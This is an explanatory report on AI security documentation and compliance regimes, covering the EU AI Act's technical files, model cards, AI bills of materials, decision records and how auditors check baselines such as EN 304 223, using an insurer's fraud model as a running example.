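For AI, DoD adds the model's test results and, where applicable, a software bill of materials to this package. It also asks for documents on the origin and reliability of the data. If a scan finds a high or critical flaw that the team can't fix before deployment, the official can either refuse authorisation or justify the decision in the plan of action, noting the remaining risk. The official is accountable for the decision, so somebody will probably read the records. However, the guide bases the bill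 of materials on OMB memorandum 22-18, one of the two that the White House rescinded in January 2026.

The Bank of Russia recommends that firms describe in their design and operating documentation how they have implemented protective measures, and that they assess how well the measures work (point 3.10). It also suggests that a firm judging a supplier check whether the measures described in the supplier's documentation are in place, and that the supplier show where its data came from.

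Russian engineers have long organised such documents by the GOST 34 series for automated systems. GOST 34.201 lists the types of document, and GOST 34.602 covers the technical assignment, the specification that a customer and a developer agree on before work begins. Later editions have updated the series, which dates from 1989, but a team would still have to add its own entries for training data and model versions.

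The EU AI Act makes technical documentation a legal duty for providers of high-risk AI systems. They have to prepare it before a system goes on the market, keep it up to date and store it for ten years afterwards. Annex IV lists the contents, including:

- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data
- test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
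- cybersecurity measures and the risk management system
- changes over the system's life

The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most systems, but an amending regulation that postponed it took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. It explains that legislators wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines before the rules applied.

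Stand-alone high-risk uses include pricing life and health insurance for individuals, but not detecting false claims. The insurer therefore probably won't need an Annex IV file for its fraud model, while the benefits agency in the earlier example may well need one for its assistant. Suppliers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. With exceptions for some open models, they must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on their models the information needed to understand the models' capabilities and limits. The insurer can already ask its supplier for that information.

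The table shows how far one set of records can serve several regimes. Everything in the Bank of Russia's column is a recommendation.

| Record | EN 304 223 | SSDF 1.1 | Bank of Russia | AI Act, Annex IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and risks | 5.1.2-1, shall | PO.1.2, PW.1.2 | Threat model | Risk management system |
| Design decisions | 5.2.4-1, shall | PW.1.2 | Protective measures in the design documentation | Choices with reasons |
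| Origin of data | 5.2.4-2, shall (public data) | PS.3.2 | Tracing of data sources | Origin, selection, labelling |
| Changes | 5.1.2-3, shall; 5.2.4-3, should (prompts) | PS.3.1 (archive of each release) | Data, code, model versions | Changes over the system's life |
| Test results | 5.2.5-3, should (sharing them) | PW.8.2 | Effectiveness of measures | Signed reports |

### Model cards and dataset documentation

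A model card is a short document about a trained model. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), Mitchell and colleagues introduced the format in 2019 to describe a model's intended use, evaluation, performance and limitations. Data cards, which Pushkarna and colleagues proposed in 2022, do the same for a dataset's origin, collection, representativeness and ethical questions. People read these cards before choosing a model, so the cards help security most at the start of a project.

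The cards often contain little information. On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, 67% of models had a card and the median card was about 238 words long, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) examined 500 cards and found that about 80% gave no information about specific training processes. An insurer that downloads such a model has no documentation for tracing a poisoned data source.

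Model cards are weakest on the information a security team needs most. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found notably poor descriptions of limitations and evaluation procedures, and a study that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and the performance others measured. These findings support ETSI's rule that operators test a system themselves before deployment, however good its card looks.

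NIST is working on a more uniform format. In July 2026 it published a first public draft of *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, with templates for datasets and models, and took comments until 16 September. NIST plans to submit the final text to a standards organisation as a proposal for a voluntary standard, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). Until then, a contract that requires "a model card" should list the required fields.

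### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, a company can search its SBOMs to see which of its systems contain that library. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes CISA's 2023 argument that SBOMs should also cover AI models and their dependencies, including data.

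The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a shared vision of an SBOM for AI in June 2025, and the detailed list followed on 12 May 2026. Germany's BSI and its Italian counterpart led the work, and CISA, the NCSC and the French, Canadian and Japanese agencies published the result with them. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) sorts 50 elements into seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
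|---|---|---|
| The list itself | 10 | Author, date, digital signature |
| System | 9 | Components, data flows, outside APIs |
| Models | 13 | Version, hash, parent model, known limitations |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, hash, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, hardware |
| Security | 4 | Controls, certificates, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to manipulation, uptime |

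The elements supplement those for ordinary software, and none is mandatory. The working group considered adding a system's level of autonomy, which would help to judge how much damage a compromise could do. It left autonomy out partly because countries may cover it in safety rules instead.

The list omits some information that would help trace an attack. It has elements for a model's version and date but not for a dataset's, so a developer could complete the dataset cluster without giving the collection date that ETSI recommends. It also has no element for system prompts. An insurer could add all three, since the working group presents the list as a minimum.

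CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), issued with 17 partner agencies on 29 July 2026, updates its SBOM guidance for all software. It applies to AI but adds no AI-specific elements, and refers readers to the G7 list. It lets SBOM authors leave out files that aren't code. A supplier might argue that this includes model weights, so a customer that wants the model listed in the SBOM should ask for it.

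The most useful rule in CISA's document is that an author who doesn't fill in a field should state whether the information is unknown or withheld. If a supplier is withholding the source of its training data, the insurer can negotiate for it, but if the supplier doesn't know the source, the insurer has a security problem.

Both lists are voluntary, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, and the BSI has published technical requirements for the SBOM's format. The insurer doesn't sell its fraud model, so the Act's requirement mostly affects the companies that sell software to the insurer.

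An AI bill of materials can be structurally complete but lack useful content. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, used a free tool to generate bills of materials for the 97,940 models, out of 2.9 million on the site, that had more than 100 downloads. Every bill contained the required structural fields, but descriptions and information on limitations and safety risks were often weak or missing because the tool could only collect what developers had published.

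The study checked whether fields were filled in but not whether the entries were true, so the documentation may be worse than the results suggest. It also covered only public models, and a supplier under contract might document its models better, particularly if payment depends on it.

### An architecture decision record

Model cards and bills of materials have no natural place for the reasons behind a design. Software teams record these in architecture decision records, a term Sotiropoulos lists in the British implementation guide. Each record covers one decision in about a page. The usual fields, which software engineer Michael Nygard proposed in 2011, are title, status, context, decision and consequences. For security, it helps to add the requirements, the rejected options, the evidence and the events that should reopen the decision.

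Here is a record for the insurer's fraud model, with an invented date, number and test results:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | 14: Type of model for fraud scoring |
| Status | Accepted on 9 March 2026 by the head of claims, who is not on the project team |
| Context | Brokers need to know whether to hold a claim back. Investigators must explain each hold. |
| Requirements | The broker interface returns one of three risk levels, never a number, and accepts 40 requests per account per day. |
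| Options | Logistic regression, gradient boosting, neural network |
| Decision | Logistic regression |
| Reasons | It caught 71% of false claims in testing, against 74% for gradient boosting, and investigators can read its weights. |
| Consequences | If brokers saw exact scores, one account could copy the model in two days. |
| Evidence | Test report of 2 March, dataset version 12, hash of the model file |
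| Reopen if | Anyone asks for exact scores or a higher request limit, or the detection rate falls below 65% |

The last row is for people who weren't involved in the decision. If a sales manager asks for exact scores two years later, after the engineer who chose the model has left, the new team can see that providing them would also mean reconsidering the choice of model.

When a team changes its mind, it should write a new record instead of editing the old one, and mark the old one as replaced, so that an investigator can still find out what the team believed at the time. A record like this would supply much of the documentation of design decisions called for in the European standard, the American framework and Annex IV.

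### Records that age

A common objection is that documentation soon stops matching the system. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that developers rarely update the documentation after major capability updates or training adjustments, and that version numbers are inconsistent or missing. An outdated record can do more harm than none if an investigator relies on it.

CISA's answer is to issue a new SBOM with every version or update, which is realistic only if most of the work is automated. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a tool that creates a signed list during training, with hashes and details of the training environment, so nobody has to reconstruct this information later. The insurer could also have its release software block any model whose hash doesn't match the latest record.

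If a record names the system version it describes, it remains accurate after a new version is released. Investigators need that record if a fault began while the old version was in use.

Rented models are harder to document because a supplier may change them without the insurer noticing. CISA acknowledges that delivering a new SBOM for every change to a cloud service could overwhelm both supplier and customer, and suggests that customers could retrieve snapshots through an API instead. At a minimum, the insurer can log the model version used for each request, if the supplier reports it.

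### Records that help attackers

A detailed list of components can also help an attacker find weaknesses. Security researcher Larry Pesce argues in Urgent Communications' *Cyberattack Gold* that someone with a database of SBOMs could search it for a known flaw and find applications that are probably vulnerable. The list would also show which tools on the device an intruder could use after breaking in. The Bank of Russia similarly includes AI model documentation among the things that attackers study and steal.

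NTIA, the US agency that wrote the original minimum elements for SBOMs, concedes in *SBOM Myths vs. Facts* (2021) that attackers can use the information in SBOMs but argues that defenders gain more. Chris Hughes, a security adviser and CISA fellow, says in ITPro's *Software inventories may give hackers 'clearer route for attacks'* that attackers already seem to manage well enough without them.

These replies are convincing for ordinary libraries, which a company can patch once it knows about a flaw, but less so for models, because no patch stops a fraudster from practising attacks on a parent model named in a public record. The G7 list nevertheless includes a model's parent, which conflicts with the NCSC's advice on reviewing publications.

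The insurer can resolve most of the conflict by keeping two versions. It can publish a short card with the purpose and general limitations, and limit details of the parent model, test failures and data sources to its own staff, auditors and customers under contract. CISA allows access controls on SBOMs as long as they don't keep the information from people entitled to it. The full version needs the same protection as the model.

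### Records that nobody reads

The White House cited the paperwork objection when it dropped the attestation rule, and some evidence supports it. The bills of materials in Erfan and colleagues' study were complete in form but often poor in content. *Model Hubs and Beyond* found that some well-documented models performed well and others didn't, so a long model card doesn't show that a model is good.

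Automation reduces the work of documentation but can't supply missing facts. Filling in the G7's 50 elements by hand, at five minutes each, would take about four hours per release, or 50 hours a year for a model that the insurer retrains monthly. Software can copy versions, hashes and dates into the list in seconds. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) uses a language model to write the prose too. But a language model can't supply the reason the team rejected gradient boosting, or the name of the clerk who labelled a claim, unless somebody recorded it, and it may generate a plausible but unfounded answer. The team should therefore spend its own time recording the reasons for its decisions and the origins of its data.

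A simple yearly test can show whether the remaining paperwork is worth keeping. A colleague picks ten training examples and asks the team where each came from, who labelled it and which model versions were trained on it. The team then tries to restore last quarter's system from its records alone. The team can consider deleting any document that helped with neither task and that no law or contract requires.

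## How is compliance checked, and do the baselines work?

Nobody has to check whether a developer meets EN 304 223. The standard contains no verification procedure and only recommends independent testers (5.2.5-2.1). A supplier can therefore declare that its language model conforms, and an insurer can accept the declaration or pay someone to check it. Other regimes rely on a hired auditor, an accountable official or a long list of tests.

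### Four ways of checking

For guidance on evaluating a system against its provisions, ETSI refers readers to a separate document, TS 104 216. That document was still in development in January 2026, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a news item from the British trade association techUK. It is unclear whether ETSI has published it since.

ETSI's older baseline for consumer devices suggests what to expect. It has a companion test method, TS 103 701, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*. Under that method, the manufacturer declares which provisions its device meets, and how. The tester judges whether the described design would meet each provision, then tests the device to see whether it matches the description. This suits a camera, because a tester can check whether its password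 is easy to guess. ETSI could treat the provision on hashes in the same way. To test the duty to withstand adversarial attacks (5.1.2-2), it would first have to name the attacks and set a pass mark.

Under Germany's AI cloud catalogue, the auditor examines the cloud provider's processes and control measures from development to operation and writes a report for customers. Customers also need a report on C5, the BSI's general catalogue for cloud services, because the AI catalogue only adds to it. The BSI doesn't choose the auditors, read their reports or certify anyone, according to its question-and-answer page, *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*. It advises customers to request new reports regularly and study them closely, because they bear any remaining risk.

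The BSI says it is an open question how far auditors can assess robustness or explainability. They can check that the provider has analysed the consequences of the model being easy to fool, taken measures and described their limits. An insurer, for example, would still have to decide whether a model that handles spelling mistakes can also handle attempted fraud.

In the United States, an official decides whether to grant a system an authorisation to operate after assessors examine documents, interview staff and test the system. The official may authorise a system with known weaknesses, so authorisation is poor evidence that a system meets the requirements. But the official can keep a system from running, which a German auditor can't.

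The Russian testing method is the most detailed of the four. Basharin (2026), a director at Swordfish Security, presented it in May in *Методика тестирования безопасности систем ИИ* ("A method for testing the security of AI systems"). FSTEC's Order 117 was the main reason for writing the method, which contains 117 requirements, though the matching number seems accidental. The requirements cover nine stages of a system's life, but six of the stages contain 99% of them. Tools scan software components whenever developers change the code, testers attack the system before release, and filters and drift monitors run while it is in use.

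Basharin treats about 25 requirements as key because regulators demand them, they guard against irreversible harm such as poisoning or leaked personal data, or they address the most common threats. The method also draws on a document that FSTEC approved in April 2026 and on risk lists from OWASP, an international software security non-profit.

### What an assessor can see

Under any of these regimes, an assessor can observe how a system behaves today but has to rely on records, or on somebody's word, for its past. Here are some mandatory provisions of EN 304 223 applied to the insurer:

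| Provision | What an assessor can do | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes for released components (5.2.4-1.2) | Calculate a file's hash and compare | Whether the file was sound before release |
| Protection of the API (5.2.2-2) | Send 41 requests from one account | Whether one person holds ten accounts |
| Separate environments (5.2.2-3) | Log in to the live system and look for training data | Whether an engineer kept a copy elsewhere |
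| Logs of system and user actions (5.4.2-1) | Do something and find it in the log | Whether anyone altered older entries |
| Origin of public training data (5.2.4-2) | Open some of the recorded addresses | What those pages contained when the developer copied them |
| Staff awareness of AI threats (5.1.1-2) | Question five employees | What the others know |
| Deletion at the end (5.5.1-2) | Search the known storage | Whether another copy survives |

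Basharin estimates that tools can do 70–80% of the checking, mostly the kind of work in the middle column. People still have to approve data sources, decide whether enough labellers agree, and stage multi-step attacks, such as a prompt injection that triggers a tool, which then leaks data. He gives no measurements for this estimate, and his employer benefits from demand for security testing.

The model itself is hard to audit, because passing a security test shows only that the chosen attacks failed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists poisoning and distillation (training a copy on another model's answers) among the risks that don't fit existing audit procedures. It concludes that although AI security standards have multiplied, organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance with them.

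### One American control, made checkable

NIST's general catalogue leaves many details to each organisation. Control RA-05, for example, calls for vulnerability scans of systems at a frequency the organisation chooses. An organisation that chose "once a year" could satisfy that part of the control even if it replaced its model every month.

In its January outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026) proposes that the organisation scan when it deploys the system, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals based on its risk assessment. An assessor could then check compliance without interpretation by comparing the dates of these events with the dates in the scan log. If an insurer retrained its fraud model 12 times last year and the log has entries for only ten of those versions, two versions went into use unscanned.

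A program can compare all 12 dates almost instantly. An auditor who picked four versions at random would have a 42% chance of missing both gaps, since $\binom{10}{4}/\binom{12}{4} = 210/495$.

The check still requires some judgement, because NIST doesn't define a "significant" change and the insurer could argue that monthly retraining isn't one. The control is also narrow, since a scan may find a library with a known flaw but won't find 250 mislabelled claims.

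Most of the outline is less definite. RA-05 is the only one of NIST's 11 sample controls with such a blank filled in, and the other ten add only explanation. For example, NIST expects organisations not to deploy models that miss their targets for quality metrics, but it lets the organisations set those targets. An assessor can still check the result against the target if the organisation wrote it down before the test.

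The overlays are also written for organisations that already have a security programme and the catalogue's standard controls for moderate-impact systems, which a small company may not have. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed.

### Who uses the baselines, and at what cost

The best adoption figures are British and cover companies that sell AI security, not necessarily those that build AI. *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, includes a survey of 50 such providers between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 92% knew the British code of practice and 86% knew the ETSI standard. Half referred to the code when they created or sold services. Providers who knew the documents rated their expected influence at 6.1 out of 10 on average, and the most common score was 5.

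These figures probably overstate the standard's reach. The survey opened 12 days before ETSI adopted EN 304 223, so some respondents may have meant the earlier specification. Security companies also have a commercial reason to know such documents. DSIT concludes that uptake would improve if the government directed awareness campaigns, incentives or enforcement at technology producers and their customers.

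Providers mentioned penetration testing more often than any other service, whichever part of the code they were asked about. Microsoft's security team ranked it well below threat modelling in 2005, so the service sold most often may be the one that helps least early in a project. Of the providers, 27% offered no services for disposing of data and models at the end of the life cycle.

Ordinary businesses have done less. DSIT carried out the fieldwork for its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from August to December 2025. *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, a summary for businesses in Northern Ireland, reports that 31% of British businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that 24% of those had measures to manage its security risks. That is about 7% of all businesses. The share among actual users may be higher than 24%, because a company that is only considering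 AI has less need for such measures.

Providers of AI security services estimated that clients paid nothing for 35% of the services and at least £50,000 a year for 37%. Only 7% of ordinary software security services cost that much. Some providers were still at the proof-of-concept stage, which may explain some of the free services. DSIT infers from the variety of prices that cost is less likely to be a significant barrier for smaller organisations. That seems optimistic, since a small company that needs one of the expensive services gains little from the free ones.

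Official cost estimates exist for related policies. A UK government impact assessment of non-statutory AI principles, which existing regulators would apply, estimated costs of £203.4 million over ten years and monetised benefits of about £36 million, for a net cost of £167.6 million. There seems to be no comparable published estimate for the British security code or for EN 304 223. Their benefits would be even harder to estimate in money, because they come from preventing successful attacks.

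### Do the baselines prevent harm?

None of these surveys compares losses at organisations that follow a baseline with losses at those that don't. EN 304 223 is a year old, so a good study of its effects is very unlikely to exist yet.

Incident counts alone can't show whether baselines work. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) cites the public AI Incident Database for a rise of 55 AI-related security breaches in 2023. That rise could reflect more attacks, wider use of AI or better reporting. To learn anything about baselines from it, researchers would also need to know which of the affected organisations followed one.

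Comparing companies that have adopted a baseline with those that haven't could mislead too. In the British breaches survey, 65% of medium-sized and 69% of large businesses reported a breach, compared with 42% of micro and 46% of small ones. Larger companies probably have more security staff, but they are also more attractive targets and better at noticing intruders. If they adopt a baseline first, a simple comparison would make baselines appear to cause breaches. Researchers would have to compare companies of similar size in similar lines of business.

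They would also need a lot of them. Suppose that a serious attack hits the AI systems of 2% of companies each year and that a baseline halves this to 1%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.02\cdot 0.98+0.01\cdot 0.99)}{(0.02-0.01)^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

companies. Insurers that sell cyber cover are well placed to run such a study, because they already see both the security questionnaires and the claims. Some providers in the DSIT survey suggested that uptake would grow if insurers demanded certain measures, which would also generate the data.

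The evidence so far comes from tests of single measures, such as benchmarks for separating instructions from data. A baseline that requires narrow permissions can reasonably be expected to reduce harm, but it is unknown how much all 72 provisions would reduce it if a hurried team implemented them.

### Scoring the documents themselves

Other researchers look for gaps in the texts instead of measuring outcomes. Madhavan and colleagues audited three documents line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a data protection toolkit from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers independently marked every passage that could weaken security if followed as written, and four industry experts reviewed the findings.

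The audit produced 136 concerns. The researchers rated each for probability from 1 to 5 and for impact from 1 to 4, then multiplied the two to get a risk score. A document's severity index is the average over its $n$ concerns:

$$RSI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i \times I_i$$

Using four metrics, Madhavan and colleagues conclude that the NIST framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed and that the ICO toolkit leaves 80% of high-risk concerns unresolved. They attribute these gaps to vague processes and too little guidance on implementation.

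The scores deserve less trust than the list of concerns. One reason is that the index multiplies ordinal ratings. Another is that it averages scores across concerns, so extra minor flaws improve a document's result. A document with five concerns that score 16 each has an average of 16. Adding 15 concerns that score 2 each would lower the average to 5.5, although the document would be worse.

The probabilities are also hard to interpret, because how often a vague sentence leads to a breach depends on who follows it and what system they run. The researchers agreed closely on whether a passage was a problem (0.84 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but settled differences over the categories by discussion. With 136 concerns in all, 69.23% can only mean nine in every 13, so reporting two decimal places overstates the method's precision.

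None of the three documents is a security baseline. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge this but complain that companies use such frameworks as if they were. The BSI describes ALTAI as a list of questions that nobody can formally audit. The percentages therefore can't be applied to EN 304 223. The total of 136 also doesn't show that AI frameworks are unusually poor, since an earlier study that Madhavan and colleagues cite found 148 issues in three digital compliance standards.

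The line-by-line reading would be worth repeating on the baselines, where it would probably catch oddities such as the wording of ETSI's provision on sharing data and models (5.5.1-1).

### Too general to test

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) describes NIST's risk framework and the NCSC's principles as valuable but mainly normative, with no mechanism for turning evidence into a reproducible result. This criticism partly serves to promote the paper's own alternative, a system of executable rules, but others have made similar complaints. Some providers in the DSIT survey found the codes ambiguous. According to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, respondents to the consultation on the British code asked for implementation guidance, and the government commissioned Sotiropoulos's guide in response. ETSI is also preparing TR 104 159, which will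 apply the standard to generative AI and be more prescriptive where necessary.

Even when a requirement is worded generally, an assessor can test any number the project sets, such as the insurer's limit of 40 requests a day. But no outsider has to approve these numbers, so a company can choose ones it already meets.

### Too heavy for small developers

If gathering evidence took half a day for each of ETSI's 49 mandatory provisions, a company would spend about five working weeks on it before paying for any tests, a serious burden for a company of three people.

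Compliance takes less work than the total number of provisions suggests, because many apply to only one role. A company that rents a model and doesn't adapt it can leave most of the developer's duties to its supplier. ETSI also lets operators consider cost when they choose controls. It doesn't offer a shorter version of the standard, but Basharin's 25 key requirements could serve as a template for one. He plans separate profiles for minimal, corporate and critical infrastructure use. Until ETSI offers a shorter version, a customer could write the dozen provisions it cares about most into a contract, though the supplier couldn't then claim to meet the whole standard.

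### Agents, retrained models and other people's models

The baselines lag behind the systems that people now build. EN 304 223 has no provision specifically on agents. Basharin leaves agents and retrieval systems to the next version of his method, and NIST put the overlay for agents last in its planned series. The BSI has decided not to update its 2021 catalogue while international work on test criteria continues.

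ETSI's rule that a system should have only the permissions it needs is general enough to apply to an agent unchanged. A harder problem is that an audit describes a single moment. ETSI (2026) considers such audits insufficient for systems that change through updates and retraining, and has published TS 104 008, a method for automated, continuing assessment. If the insurer's release software already blocks models whose hash doesn't match, it could also require a recent scan and a test report. This would catch missing checks immediately, but it wouldn't show whether the test was any good.

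Using models obtained from others weakens the checks in a different way. ETSI acknowledges that some of the developer's provisions are less applicable to systems that use open-source models. If the insurer downloads a free model, there may be no developer who will answer an auditor's questions, and the insurer has to test the model itself. If it rents a model, it can at least question the supplier, and an audit report under the German catalogue can give customers information they couldn't collect themselves.

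### Several regimes at once

A language model supplier with customers in several countries may need two audit reports for a German hospital, an authorisation package for an American agency and evidence of conformity with EN 304 223 for an insurer. The AI Act adds its own procedures for high-risk systems. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues), an analysis from Germany's accreditation body, explains that these procedures differ by type of system and rely partly on procedures from other EU laws.

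Some of the overlap is shrinking. DSIT intends to update the British code to match the ETSI standard, and ETSI's mappings to other frameworks show which requirements correspond, though evidence that meets one requirement won't necessarily meet its counterpart. Because ETSI and Booth and colleagues differ on retesting after an update, a supplier that followed the European text exactly might have no test results for the updated model to show an American customer. It would do better to test after every retraining and keep one set of dated results for both frameworks.
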